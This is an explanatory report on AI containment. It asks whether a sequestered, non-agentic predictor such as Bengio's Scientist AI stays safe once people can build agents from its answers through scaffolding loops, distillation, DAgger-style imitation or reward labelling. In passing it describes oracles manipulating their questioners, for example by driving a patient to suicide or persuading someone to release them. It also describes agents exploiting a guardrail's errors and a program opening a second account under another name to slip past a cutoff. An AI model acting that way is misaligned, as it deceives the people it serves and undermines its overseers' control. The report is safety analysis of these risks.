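# Can a sequestered, non-agentic oracle stay safe if its answers can be used to build agents?

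## What is a sequestered, non-agentic oracle?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. The person who asks decides what to do with the answer. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong. Oracles are appealing because a hospital could ask which of forty compounds is most likely to shrink a tumour, or a central bank could ask what a rate rise would do to unemployment, without putting an AI in charge of the patients or the money.

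Since 2025, most of the discussion has been about predictors, models that return probabilities for statements. Given the statement "this bridge will stand for another twenty years", a predictor might return 0.97 and do nothing else. The best-known proposal is Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

An oracle is sequestered if nothing leaves it except approved answers. It has no network connection and no actuators (robot arms, bank accounts, or anything else that acts directly on the world), and no outsider can reach its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Even a very large model's weights fit on a handful of disks, and anyone who has them can run the model without the owner's restrictions.

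### Agents, policies and the interrupted loop

Calling an oracle non-agentic is a stronger claim than calling it sequestered. An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. A trading program that buys wheat because it forecasts a price rise is an agent, though a narrow one. *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, divides an agent's work into five steps. The agent observes the world, builds a model of it, forecasts the results of each possible action, chooses an action by how much it values those results, and carries it out. It then observes what happened and repeats the process.

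A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. A thermostat's whole policy is "heat below 19 degrees, otherwise stay off", which involves no forecasting. A strong chess player's policy is much larger and can contain hidden forecasting. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) contrast a chess program that searches a tree of continuations before it moves with a neural network that proposes a move at once, because its planning is implicit in what it learned. So the lack of a visible search is poor evidence that a system does no planning, and a model that learns to copy good moves may also learn some of the planning behind them.

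The obvious way to make an oracle is to have the machine choose a plan and let people decide whether to carry it out. Arbital explains why limiting the machine to a text channel does not achieve this on its own. If the machine still picks whatever output it expects to lead to the best results by its own measure, U, then writing the answer is its action and the readers are part of its environment. It picks the plan π with the highest E[U | do(π)], the expected value of U given that it outputs π. That value depends on whether the readers follow the plan, so an answer that manipulates them can score well. A true planning oracle picks the plan with the highest E[U | do(π), people follow the plan]. Because it assumes people will follow the plan, it gains nothing from being persuasive. A predictor only forecasts outcomes, leaving whoever asked to rank them and choose a plan.

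### The isolation design of 2012

The classic plan for containing an oracle comes from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*. They allow that the oracle may have its own goals, possibly flawed, and put several layers of control around it. The first layer is physical isolation. The oracle runs on hardware in one place, has no manipulators, and is connected to the outside only by a channel for questions and data and a channel for answers. The operators also reset it to a saved earlier state after each answer, which makes it hard for the oracle to use one answer to set up the next. Because the oracle might still persuade someone to release it, the designers also try to control its motives, for instance by making it indifferent to whether a particular event happens.

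Much of the paper is about human weaknesses, because an oracle could manipulate the people who question it, much as a con artist would. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also remark that spatial restrictions don't solve the separate problem of what the answers contain. This problem remains even if the answers don't manipulate the reader. A shielded room stops radio signals, but it doesn't affect whether the approved text is a soup recipe or the source code of an autonomous program.

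### Tool and agent as two programs

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to how members of the institute, a research organisation devoted to safe AI, discussed oracles. They tended to picture an oracle as an unfriendly agent trapped in a box. Karnofsky proposed Google Maps as a better model. It considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best, and it has no goal that deceiving the driver would serve.

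Karnofsky then wrote out the tool and the agent as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed data set D. The tool then gives a user a summary of the best action, its likely effects and the runners-up, whereas the agent executes the best action.

He meant this as good news, because programmers who can separate the calculation from what follows it can choose only to display the result. But it is much less comforting that anyone who receives the tool's output already has the product of the difficult step. An earlier sketch of Karnofsky's, which Eliezer Yudkowsky reprinted in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), shows this almost by accident. The program runs through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, keeps the best action, and reports it. If the program executed that action instead of reporting it, it would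 be an agent.

Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute researcher who wrote the reply, thought the sketch hid most of the difficulty. No real program can run through all possible actions, so it needs a cleverer way of searching, which brings its own risks. Reporting is also hard, because the true explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue moved a pawn is a search tree of billions of move sequences. These are good objections to the claim that tools are safe, but they don't make it harder to convert a tool into an agent. If anything, the agent is easier to write, since a machine can play a move without having it explained.

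### Three ways for an oracle project to end badly

The oracle itself may steer people. In his reply, Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The oracle, which scores its answers by their results, reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky has also argued, as LessWrong summarises it, that every oracle will be agent-like, because finding the few correct beliefs among many wrong ones is already a goal-directed search, and extra computing power would help achieve that goal. Whether this holds for a predictor depends on how people train it.

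Even when an oracle works exactly as intended, its owner may read its answers and use them to do harm. Bengio and colleagues mention designing bioweapons and explosives, and tailoring propaganda to sway an election.

The rest of this report concerns the remaining danger, that someone uses the oracle's answers to build an agent elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues list this separately from misuse. Their example is a user who sets up a system that repeatedly asks the oracle what an agent would do to reach some goal and then executes the replies. They add that a user might do this inadvertently. Harm is therefore possible even if the builder means well and the oracle is honest and has no goals, because the new system acts without anyone approving each step. A safety proof about the oracle may not cover such a system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues,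 2026) proves a result about steering by the predictor itself, and places both human misuse and agents built on top of the predictor outside its scope.

### Four routes from answers to an agent

We call the result an agentic copy, meaning an agent with some of the oracle's ability. The word "copy" is loose, since the agent doesn't have to contain the oracle's weights.

One route is a scaffold, ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and acts on what it returns. A short script could query a predictor for the probability that each of ten possible trades will make money, send the best one to the exchange, and include the new prices in its next query. The predictor only estimates probabilities. Many current agents are built in this general way. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), for example, separates the backbone language model from the scaffolding around it, such as a file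 system, command-line access and the code that manages what the model reads.

Another route is distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student trains on many of the oracle's answers and learns to answer new questions in a similar way. Its owner can then train it further, give it tools and connect it to the internet. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in order to improve their own models. The laboratories did not have Claude's weights, so the case shows that rivals will go to great trouble to get a model's answers alone. It is not evidence of how many answers a sequestered oracle would release, because Claude is a commercial assistant open to the public.

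A student model can also learn from a teacher's grades, without example answers to imitate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that malicious actors have a model grade responses and then extract the reasoning behind its grades. This variant is more worrying for a predictor, because all a predictor does is judge what is true or likely.

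A user can also ask an oracle for the plans or code of an agent and then build it. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong argued that a planning oracle might propose an agent without being asked for one. Suppose its controller asks for the best realistic plan to reach some goal using the controller's resources. The most powerful of those resources is the oracle itself, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the oracle into an agent with that goal. The plan might not do this explicitly; it might only arrange for people to consult the oracle often and always follow its advice. This argument applies to systems that search for plans. A predictor doesn't propose plans, so its user would have to supply candidate designs and ask which is most likely to work. That is slower, but a program could generate the candidates.

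The last route is to steal the weights and run the model with no restrictions at all.

| Route | What has to leave the oracle's site | Does isolation block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Answers, one after another | No |
| Student model | A large number of answers | No |
| Agent built from designs | A few detailed answers | No |
| Stolen weights | The weights | Yes, if it holds |

Only stealing the weights requires a breach of the oracle's isolation. The other routes use approved answers, which the owner built the oracle to give. The owner could slow or hinder these routes by having a clerk carry each answer out by hand, capping the volume of output, or refusing certain questions. But the cap and the refusals restrict the answers themselves, so they would have to work differently from the walls around the oracle. The clerk only adds delay, which would make a trading agent useless but barely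 affect an agent planning a year-long campaign.

### The argument, step by step

Put as premises, the case against relying on the oracle's own safety runs as follows.

1. The oracle has no goals, does not steer people, and is sequestered.
2. To be useful, it must give people answers that help them choose actions well.
3. People who receive such answers can build an agentic copy from them, by a scaffold, by distillation or from designs, without the weights.
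4. The constraints that made the oracle safe do not carry over to the copy.
5. Someone with access to the answers will want to build one.
6. No rule about which questions to allow, and no limit on or alteration of the answers, prevents this while leaving the oracle useful.
7. The copy adds danger beyond that of the agents people would have built anyway.
8. Therefore an oracle can be safe in itself and still make the world more dangerous through its answers.

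Premise 1 is a large concession made for the sake of argument. If it is false, the oracle is dangerous for reasons that predate this argument. Premise 3 holds if any one of its routes works, but premise 7 depends heavily on how much of the oracle's ability carries over.

Considerable evidence supports premise 5. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, points out that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the rest of the system can at most double its speed. A firm that removes the overseer will therefore outcompete firms that keep one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise treats the pressure to cut human oversight as a significant driver toward autonomy, even where non-agentic designs are available. Most software already acts without asking, as Yudkowsky observed in his reply; a car doesn't display a suggestion each time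 it adjusts the fuel mix. Karnofsky considered the possibility that people would race to build agents for power, and answered that the remedy would be security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones. That answer accepts that the incentive exists and shifts the burden to premise 6, or to some authority outside the oracle project.

Premises 6 and 7 are the most open to challenge. Premise 6 is that no remedy exists, so a single workable filter would refute it. Premise 7 is a comparison with a world without an oracle, where people are also building agents. Arbital raises a related difficulty for anyone who wants an AI that only answers questions, which is how they would use it to avert the consequences of somebody else building a more agentic AI.

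## How does a program that calls the oracle become an agent?

Suppose a company has access to a sequestered predictor and wants to become its country's largest seller of electric bicycles within a year. Each Monday it can cut a price, open a shop, sue a competitor, or do one of seventeen other things. A short program could run the whole campaign:

1. Record the history h, which is everything the program has done and observed so far.
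2. For each available action a, ask the predictor for Q(goal | h, do(a)), the probability that the company reaches its goal, given that history, if the program now takes action a.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Observe the results, add them to h, and repeat from step 2 the following Monday.

This program is an agent. It gets its predictions from the predictor and its goal from its programmer, and it chooses using one line of code that finds the largest of twenty numbers.

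Resetting the oracle between answers, as the 2012 isolation plan proposed, doesn't interrupt the loop, because the program keeps the history itself and sends it with every question. In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues specify a stateless predictor, whose answer depends only on the current query. That query includes the history, so the predictor needs no memory.

### Seeing and doing

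The notation do(a) comes from the study of causation, where it distinguishes making something happen from seeing that it happened. In an example from Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), seeing smoke is a reason to expect a fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine is not.

A program that ignored this difference would choose badly. For example, most companies in the predictor's data might have cut their prices only when they were already failing. A price cut would then be a sign of trouble, and companies that made one would seldom become market leaders, even if the cut helped them. With do(a), the predictor estimates what would happen if the program set the price, regardless of why companies usually cut theirs.

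The owner of an oracle can't easily leave this ability out. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to answer do() questions about its own published answers, since a published price forecast can move the market. They also want it to serve as a guardrail, a check that withholds an answer or action judged too likely to cause harm. The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it stays silent. A program could use an oracle that does this well to select actions well too, by asking how likely each action is to achieve a goal and picking the one with the highest probability.

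### Who acts next week?

One Monday's decision doesn't settle the year, so the query has to assume something about the other Mondays. Levine's mathematics shows where the assumption enters. In his model an agent sees only part of the world, and the probability of a whole course of events is a long product:

p(z₁) × p(x₁ | z₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × T(z₂ | z₁, a₁) × p(x₂ | z₂) × π(a₂ | h₂) × …

Here z is the state of the world, x is what the agent observes of it, and T gives the chance of each next state after an action. The agent's policy, π, appears at every step, so the product has no definite value until someone specifies how the agent will behave later. In chess, for example, a queen sacrifice may win for a grandmaster who has seen the follow-up and lose for a beginner who hasn't, so the answer to "do I win if I sacrifice the queen?" depends on who plays the remaining moves.

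The simplest fix is to name a policy that takes over, for example "competent managers run the company from next week". If the forecasts are exact, the program will reach the goal at least as often as those managers would, because each week it takes an action with at least as good a forecast as the one they would have taken. The programmer can then repeat this, asking for forecasts in which the improved program takes over, to get a program that is at least as good and possibly better.

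It would be more realistic to assume from the start that the program carries on. But then the predictor has to forecast its own later answers, because those will determine the program's later actions, and such forecasts can be self-fulfilling. If the predictor rates a foreign shop as hopeless because it expects the program never to follow it up, it may rate the follow-up as hopeless too, and so the program never follows it up. Bengio and colleagues discuss this circularity for published predictions in general. They require a prediction to match what the predictor would forecast after accounting for the effect of publishing it, and they note that several numbers, or none, may meet this requirement.

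A third possibility is to assume the best available action at every later step. The question then implicitly requires planning, because the predictor can't answer it without some estimate of what those actions are.

### A thousand questions

With 20 options in each of 50 working weeks, the program sends the oracle 20 × 50 = 1,000 questions. There are 20^50, or about 10^65, possible sequences of actions to compare. Even that number leaves out chance, since a complete plan would also include what to do after each possible outcome.

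The program avoids a large search only because the predictor can forecast long-run outcomes. If the predictor could forecast only one week ahead, the program would have to string forecasts together and compare 160,000 sequences each Monday just to look four weeks ahead. A predictor is therefore much more useful to an agent if it is good at answering questions like "will this company lead the market in December?" than if it is only good at predicting next week's sales.

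A thousand questions a year is also very few. A clerk who spent a minute carrying out each answer by hand would be busy for about twenty minutes a week.

### AIXI, the ideal case

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that combines a universal predictor with a planning rule. The predictor, which Ray Solomonoff had proposed earlier, uses every computer program that would have produced the observations so far. It gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. Its forecast is the weighted average of those programs' next outputs.

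With two steps to go, the planning rule is to choose the action a₁ that maximises

Σ over e₁ of [ max over a₂ of Σ over e₂ of (r₁ + r₂) · ξ(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂) ]

where e is what the agent perceives at each step, r is the reward it receives as part of e, and ξ is Solomonoff's predictor. The rule averages over what might happen and takes the best action at each point, alternating between the two until the last step. So AIXI makes the third assumption above, that every later action is the best one.

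Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can work through every possible program and the nested maximisation grows exponentially with the number of steps. But the formula separates prediction from agency completely. Removing the maximisation and the rewards leaves ξ, an idealised oracle with no goals. Changing the rewards changes the agent's goal but not ξ, so one predictor can serve any goal. Levine similarly divides realistic agents into a model of the world and a utility function, and remarks that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb.

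Levine also recounts a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about deriving a predictor from an agent, rather than the reverse. If an agent has a known goal and performs almost as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment, its choices alone are enough to work out an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that matters to the goal. The theorem covers only decisions scored immediately, with no chain of consequences. Within that limit, it implies that any robust agent must already have, in some form, the answers to do() questions. A builder with a good oracle gets those answers without training an agent to learn them.

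### Acting by imitation

Choosing from a menu works for the bicycle company, but many actions are pieces of text, such as emails or computer programs, and there are too many possible texts to list. An ordinary language model could draft candidates for the predictor to rate. Bengio and colleagues allow for a similar arrangement, in which a scaffold calls both an untrusted agentic model and the predictor. They accept that the whole system may then be agentic even though the predictor isn't.

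The predictor might not need the help. Language models write by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, whereas a Scientist AI predictor estimates how likely whole statements are to be true. Bengio and colleagues argue in Claim 4.9 that one can in principle recover next-token predictions from these estimates. For example, if an email begins "Please sell", one can form, for each possible next token, the statement that the email continues with that token. The statement is true if the sender wrote any of the possible emails that begin with "Please sell" followed by that token. The probabilities of these statements are the next-token probabilities a language model would give.

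The predictor accepts statements joined by "or", so a program can ask how likely the next token is to be in the first half of the vocabulary, choose a half at random using that probability, and repeat until one token is left. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, this takes 16 questions per token, rather than the tens of thousands needed to ask about each possible token separately. An email of 500 tokens would take 8,000 questions, which is far more than the bicycle program asks in a year, but a computer could get through them quickly.

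Bengio and colleagues make the claim to show that their design keeps all of a language model's expressive power. They call it an engineering requirement, have not tested it, and don't mention agents when discussing it. But it seems clear that a program could use the predictor to behave like an agent without ever asking which action is best. The predictor's data record who wrote what and when, and many of those writers were pursuing goals. A program could ask what a skilled negotiator would write next, send that message, add the reply to the history and ask again. It could also stipulate that the negotiator went on to get the deal, which would favour the sort of message that tends to succeed.

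Bengio and colleagues label most of the training text as things people said, rather than as facts, partly so that the predictor won't absorb human drives such as self-preservation. But if Claim 4.9 holds, the predictor can still reproduce the writing of people who have those drives, for anyone who asks. It would only be predicting what such a person would write, but the program still sends the message. Imitation limits how capable the program can be, because a copy of a negotiator is unlikely to be much better than the best negotiators in the data, whereas the loop that queries the predictor about outcomes is limited only by the quality of the forecasts.

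### Bengio's plan to build the agent on purpose

Bengio accepts that an oracle is easy to turn into an agent, and he intends to do it. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him in April 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Wiblin raised the criticism that anyone could turn this kind of oracle into an agent by asking which action would achieve a goal. Bengio had just described doing so himself. With an honest predictor, he said, "you can actually just produce a policy out of it". His query asks for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A year earlier, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) had presented the work as a possible path to safe agents. The emphasis on agents has since grown, and Wiblin writes in a summary of the interview that the demand for agents was, until recently, the biggest practical objection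 to Scientist AI.

Bengio worries most that an agent will learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, since every neural network makes some. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the scores they earn. If one team trains an agent this way and another trains the guardrail, the agent may find actions that the guardrail wrongly passes, much as users find prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions. He proposes using one network for both jobs and controlling how it is trained for each. The network would also estimate how uncertain its own answers are, and training would keep the agent away from actions where the guardrail's answer is uncertain. He expects an agent built this way to keep the predictor's mathematical guarantees, though the 2026 proof covers only the predictor.

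Even if this works, the protection covers only the agent that the oracle's owner trains. Bengio acknowledges this when he calls the fully adversarial case hopeless. A customer who receives only answers can't train the network, but doesn't need to, because they can write a separate loop that calls the oracle and leave the safety goal out of the question they send it.

### Is the predictor itself an agent?

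In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues call a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and say that a classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities is not goal-directed. Critics reply that a classifier trained to rate chess moves by quality would play chess if its top-rated output were relabeled "my move". Because the relabeling changes nothing inside the model, they doubt that a sharp line separates agents from non-agents.

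Defenders answer that agency depends on what training makes a system try to do, and that this is a matter of degree. The most agentic system would be one trained for years to raise a company's share price, acting many times a second and seeing the results. Language models trained by reinforcement learning on shorter tasks are less agentic. The least agentic system would be one trained only on whether its answers match the data, regardless of what the answers later cause. A powerful agent is worrying because it picks its outputs to bring about a result, so if people try to prevent the result, it picks different outputs. An oracle's answers should stay the same whatever people plan to do with them.

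Levine describes a test for thermostats that also helps here. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater will keep chilling the room it was built to warm. The chess classifier would fail in much the same way if the rules changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins. It would keep rating moves that are good in ordinary chess highly, and lose. The bicycle program would adapt much better if the government began to tax price cuts. It would add the new law to its history, the forecasts would change, and it would choose something else.

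The predictor only answers a new question accurately. Its forecast for each action would stay the same even if its users did the opposite of the top-ranked action. So the defenders are right about the predictor, but the program around it still adjusts its behaviour to reach a goal, which is the property they find worrying. Some defenders concede that a scaffold with feedback from the world could produce dangerous agency, just as long-run reinforcement learning can.

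The chess example also understates how easily this can happen, because the loop needs no code. A manager who reads the twenty numbers every Monday and always takes the top-ranked option is following the program's policy. Unlike a script, the manager can refuse, but that makes little difference if they never do.

### How capable would such an agent be?

The success of present-day agents doesn't show that a scaffold alone is enough to turn a model into an agent. According to Levine, in 2019 AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person seconds, and in May 2026 they succeeded at the same rate on tasks that would take about sixteen hours. Over the same period, developers made the underlying models larger, improved the scaffolds and added reinforcement learning, and today's strong agents have benefited from all three. A fairer test would compare the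 same model in the same scaffold before and after reinforcement learning.

Even that test would use a language model, which predicts text, whereas the agent here relies on a predictor of outcomes. This could make a large difference, because much of what a system learns through reinforcement learning, over many trials, is which actions tend to succeed in which situations. A sufficiently good oracle would supply the same information on request, as Q(goal | h, do(a)), so its scaffolded agent might need little or no training of its own. But Bengio and colleagues have so far set out requirements for such an oracle and arguments that it would work. They have not yet shown that a large one forecasts well.

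Forecast errors also limit the agent, because choosing the action with the highest forecast favours actions that the predictor overrates. Suppose all twenty options have a true chance of success of 50%, and the predictor's errors are independent and bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest forecast will then be 59% on average, or 74% with a million options. So a builder who generates more options to strengthen the agent will increasingly select for the predictor's errors. The builder can remedy this by marking down uncertain forecasts, if the predictor reports how uncertain each one is. Bengio wants it to report this for safety reasons, but the same information would make an outsider's agent more competent.

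A scaffolded predictor would probably make a strong agent where the options are few, the decisions are slow and the predictor's data contain many similar cases. Business strategy and political campaigning fit this description fairly well. The agent would be weaker at writing software or operating a computer, where each task takes thousands of small actions and something has to propose them. A builder could train a separate model to propose actions, with reinforcement learning if necessary, and use the oracle's predictions to choose among them.

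### Cutting off access

This route to an agent has one safety advantage, which is that the program depends on the oracle for every decision, so the oracle's owner can stop it by refusing to answer. Without forecasts to compare, the bicycle program can't choose among its twenty actions. A student model trained on the oracle's answers, however, keeps working without the oracle.

The owner still has to find out which customer is running the agent, which is hard because twenty business questions a week look much like a manager's. Whatever the agent has already done also stays done, and its builder may be able to switch to another, weaker predictor. A subtler problem arises if the program's options include opening a second account under another name. The oracle would honestly report that the company is more likely to reach its goal with a spare account, and the program would open one.

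## How can an agent be trained on the oracle's answers?

The bicycle company's programmer could use the oracle's answers to train a student model that chooses the actions itself, instead of consulting the oracle every Monday.

Several companies publish the weights of capable language models, so a builder can start with a student that already reads, writes and programs, and use the oracle only to improve it. The three main ways to do this differ in what the builder asks the oracle.

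| Method | Question for the oracle | What the training does | What else the builder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | What would an expert do here? | Makes the student's choices match the answers | A list of situations |
| Reward labelling | Which of these two outcomes is better? | Rewards the student for reaching outcomes like the better ones | Somewhere for the student to practise |
| Simulation | What happens after this action? | Lets the student practise inside the forecasts | A way to score the results |

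### Imitation

Suppose the builder writes out 100,000 situations that a bicycle company might face. For each situation s, the builder asks the predictor how likely a first-rate manager would be to take each of the twenty available actions. The answers form a probability distribution, p(a | s). The student has a distribution of its own, π(a | s), and training adjusts the student's weights to minimise

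the average over s of Σ over a of p(a | s) × log [ p(a | s) / π(a | s) ]

This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the student gives every action the same probability as the oracle, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. If the oracle names a single action, minimising the divergence means making that action as probable as possible.

The expert could be the bicycle program instead of a human, since the program always takes the action with the best forecast. The builder would record what it does and train the student to copy it. The student would learn to make in one step a choice that takes the program twenty questions, and the skill of the managers in the oracle's data would no longer limit the student.

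The Chinese company DeepSeek tried imitation on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained its model R1 by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. It then trained smaller open models to reproduce about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions that it had checked. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, one of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems, while R1 solved 79.8%. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, solved only 47.0%, so at this size copying a strong model worked much better than trial and error.

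These students learned to solve problems, not to act over time. Nearly all the examples were one question and one answer. The answers were also very informative, averaging more than 5,000 tokens, because R1 writes out its reasoning. A predictor that returns "0.97" gives a student far less to copy. To get worked solutions from it, the builder would have to use it to write text, which Bengio and colleagues argue is possible in principle.

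Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, came closer to training an agent. Four doctoral students worked with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 78 programming and research tasks, continuing with each until it succeeded. Recordings of this work contain the model's reasoning, the commands it gave and their results. The team then trained GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion weights, on those 78 recordings alone. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. The same model trained on 10,000 examples from another collection reached 47.8%.

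This result may show less than it seems to. The developers of GLM-4.5 had designed it for agentic work, so the recordings may mainly have brought out an ability it already had. Without access to command-line tools, its average score on other benchmarks rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%. The test tasks may also closely resemble the training tasks. The paper's example of a training request is to build the board game Gomoku in five stages, and one of the ten test tasks is to build a Gomoku game.

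Still, the 78 recordings come to only about 3.3 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used. If so little text can turn a capable open model into a good agent, a builder may need the oracle more for the quality of its judgement than for making the model an agent.

### Ability or style?

Imitation looked much less promising in an earlier experiment. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. Human raters judged about 70% of the trained models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes did worse.

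The student models had picked up ChatGPT's style. Before training on ChatGPT's answers, the model used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT used one, and afterwards in 81%. Its answers sounded equally confident whether or not they were true. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model acquires most of its knowledge in its original training, and that a modest amount of imitation mostly teaches it how to present what it already knows.

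Narrow imitation did much better in the same study. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20% before training and 15% after training on general conversations. When it was trained instead on about 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test, it scored 27%, not far below ChatGPT's 31%.

DeepSeek's results two years later fit this pattern better than they first appear to. Its student models improved greatly, but mostly in mathematics and programming, which made up three quarters of their training examples. DeepSeek also used nearly thirty times as much text, checked the solutions, and started from better open models. Its experiments don't separate these causes, but they do show that imitation can transfer more than style.

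This suggests that a builder with access to an oracle could realistically copy a particular skill, such as running an advertising campaign. Copying everything a powerful oracle knows about medicine would be much harder, and might take an amount of text closer to what the oracle learned from.

### Why answers on demand are worth more than an archive

A student that learns from records sees only the situations that the expert encountered. Good managers seldom run out of cash, so their records contain little about what to do with an empty bank account. A slightly worse student will run out of cash sooner or later, and will have seen few examples of what to do then.

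Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula for how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the student picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. Then

cost of the student ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

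One factor of T arises because the student has T chances to make a mistake, and the other because a mistake can spoil all the later steps.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, T²ε is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, so under this formula the student could get every step wrong. The actual figure is lower, but still bad. If the first mistake ruins every later step, the student gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average. In an example that Ross and colleagues cite, where a second mistake can cancel the first, the average is about 29.

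Their remedy is to let the student make its mistakes during training and ask the expert about them. They call the procedure DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the student on records of the expert.
2. Let the student act, and note every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the student, and repeat from step 2.

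If the student ends up disagreeing with the expert in 1% of the situations it reaches itself, it makes Tε = 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake on average, instead of 29 or 37.

This comparison counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. The general bound on the extra harm is uTε, where u is the most harm that one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can repair the damage within a few steps, u is small. When a wrong action bankrupts the company, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. The 1% is also harder to achieve, because the student now has to do well in a wider range of situations, including those its own bad decisions create.

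Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game whose track floats in space. A person steered, and the student learned to steer from images of the screen. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each, the student never fell off. A student that only copied the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because most of them looked alike and none showed how to recover.

In a second test, the students played Super Mario Bros., and the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate the result of each action. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A student that had only watched it would get stuck right up against an obstacle and fail to jump, because the planner had never been in that position.

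An oracle would be an excellent teacher for DAgger. Human experts get tired, and few have seen a bicycle company in the state a half-trained student's mistakes would leave it in. A stateless predictor takes any history as input, including one full of mistakes. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues more generally that data points differ in value, and that a learner that can choose its own data can learn more efficiently. So publishing a fixed archive of answers probably helps people train agents much less than letting customers keep asking questions, even if the archive contains more answers.

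### DAgger for language models

Developers now train language models in much the same way, under the name on-policy distillation. The student writes a text, and the teacher assesses each token given everything the student has written so far. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to minimise

the average over the student's own texts of Σ over t of KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ p(· | s_t) )

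where s_t is the question plus the student's first t − 1 tokens, π is the student and p the teacher. Here the student's distribution comes first in the KL divergence, so the training mainly penalises the student for writing things that the teacher finds improbable. According to *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026), this amounts to reinforcement learning in which the reward is the probability that the teacher gives to the student's text. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models whose developers have adopted it.

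The method needs the teacher's probabilities, which Gudibande and colleagues noted that commercial chatbots generally hide, but a predictor is built to provide them. In the version that needs the fewest questions, the teacher gives only the probability of each token the student wrote, so the builder asks one question per token. Assessing a 500-token email would take 500 questions, compared with 8,000 to write one with the predictor, and what the student learns carries over to later emails.

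On-policy distillation doesn't always work. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that text written by weak students drifts into errors or gibberish, and proposes letting the teacher influence part of the writing. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) summarises research finding that distillation succeeds only when the student and teacher have compatible ways of thinking. An oracle trained to estimate whether statements are true may be a poor match as a teacher for an ordinary language model.

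### Reward labelling

An agent trained to imitate the oracle will normally be no better than the oracle. But models, like people, can often judge a performance that they couldn't give, so an agent trained by reward labelling, where the oracle scores its attempts, may come to outperform the oracle.

The builder first shows the oracle many pairs of outcomes and asks which is better. A predictor has no preferences, so the builder would ask how likely each outcome is to lead to the goal, and count the likelier one as better. The builder then fits a reward model, a usually small network that gives each outcome o a score r(o), chosen so that

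P(o₁ is better than o₂) = e^r(o₁) / ( e^r(o₁) + e^r(o₂) )

matches the oracle's judgements as closely as possible. If one outcome scores 3 and another scores 1, for example, the model puts the probability that the first is better at 88%. Finally, the student practises by reinforcement learning and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can.

A builder could skip the reward model and use the oracle's forecast as the reward at every step. But reinforcement learning can take hundreds of millions of steps, and a reward model trained on a limited number of the oracle's answers can supply rewards for all of them with little compute.

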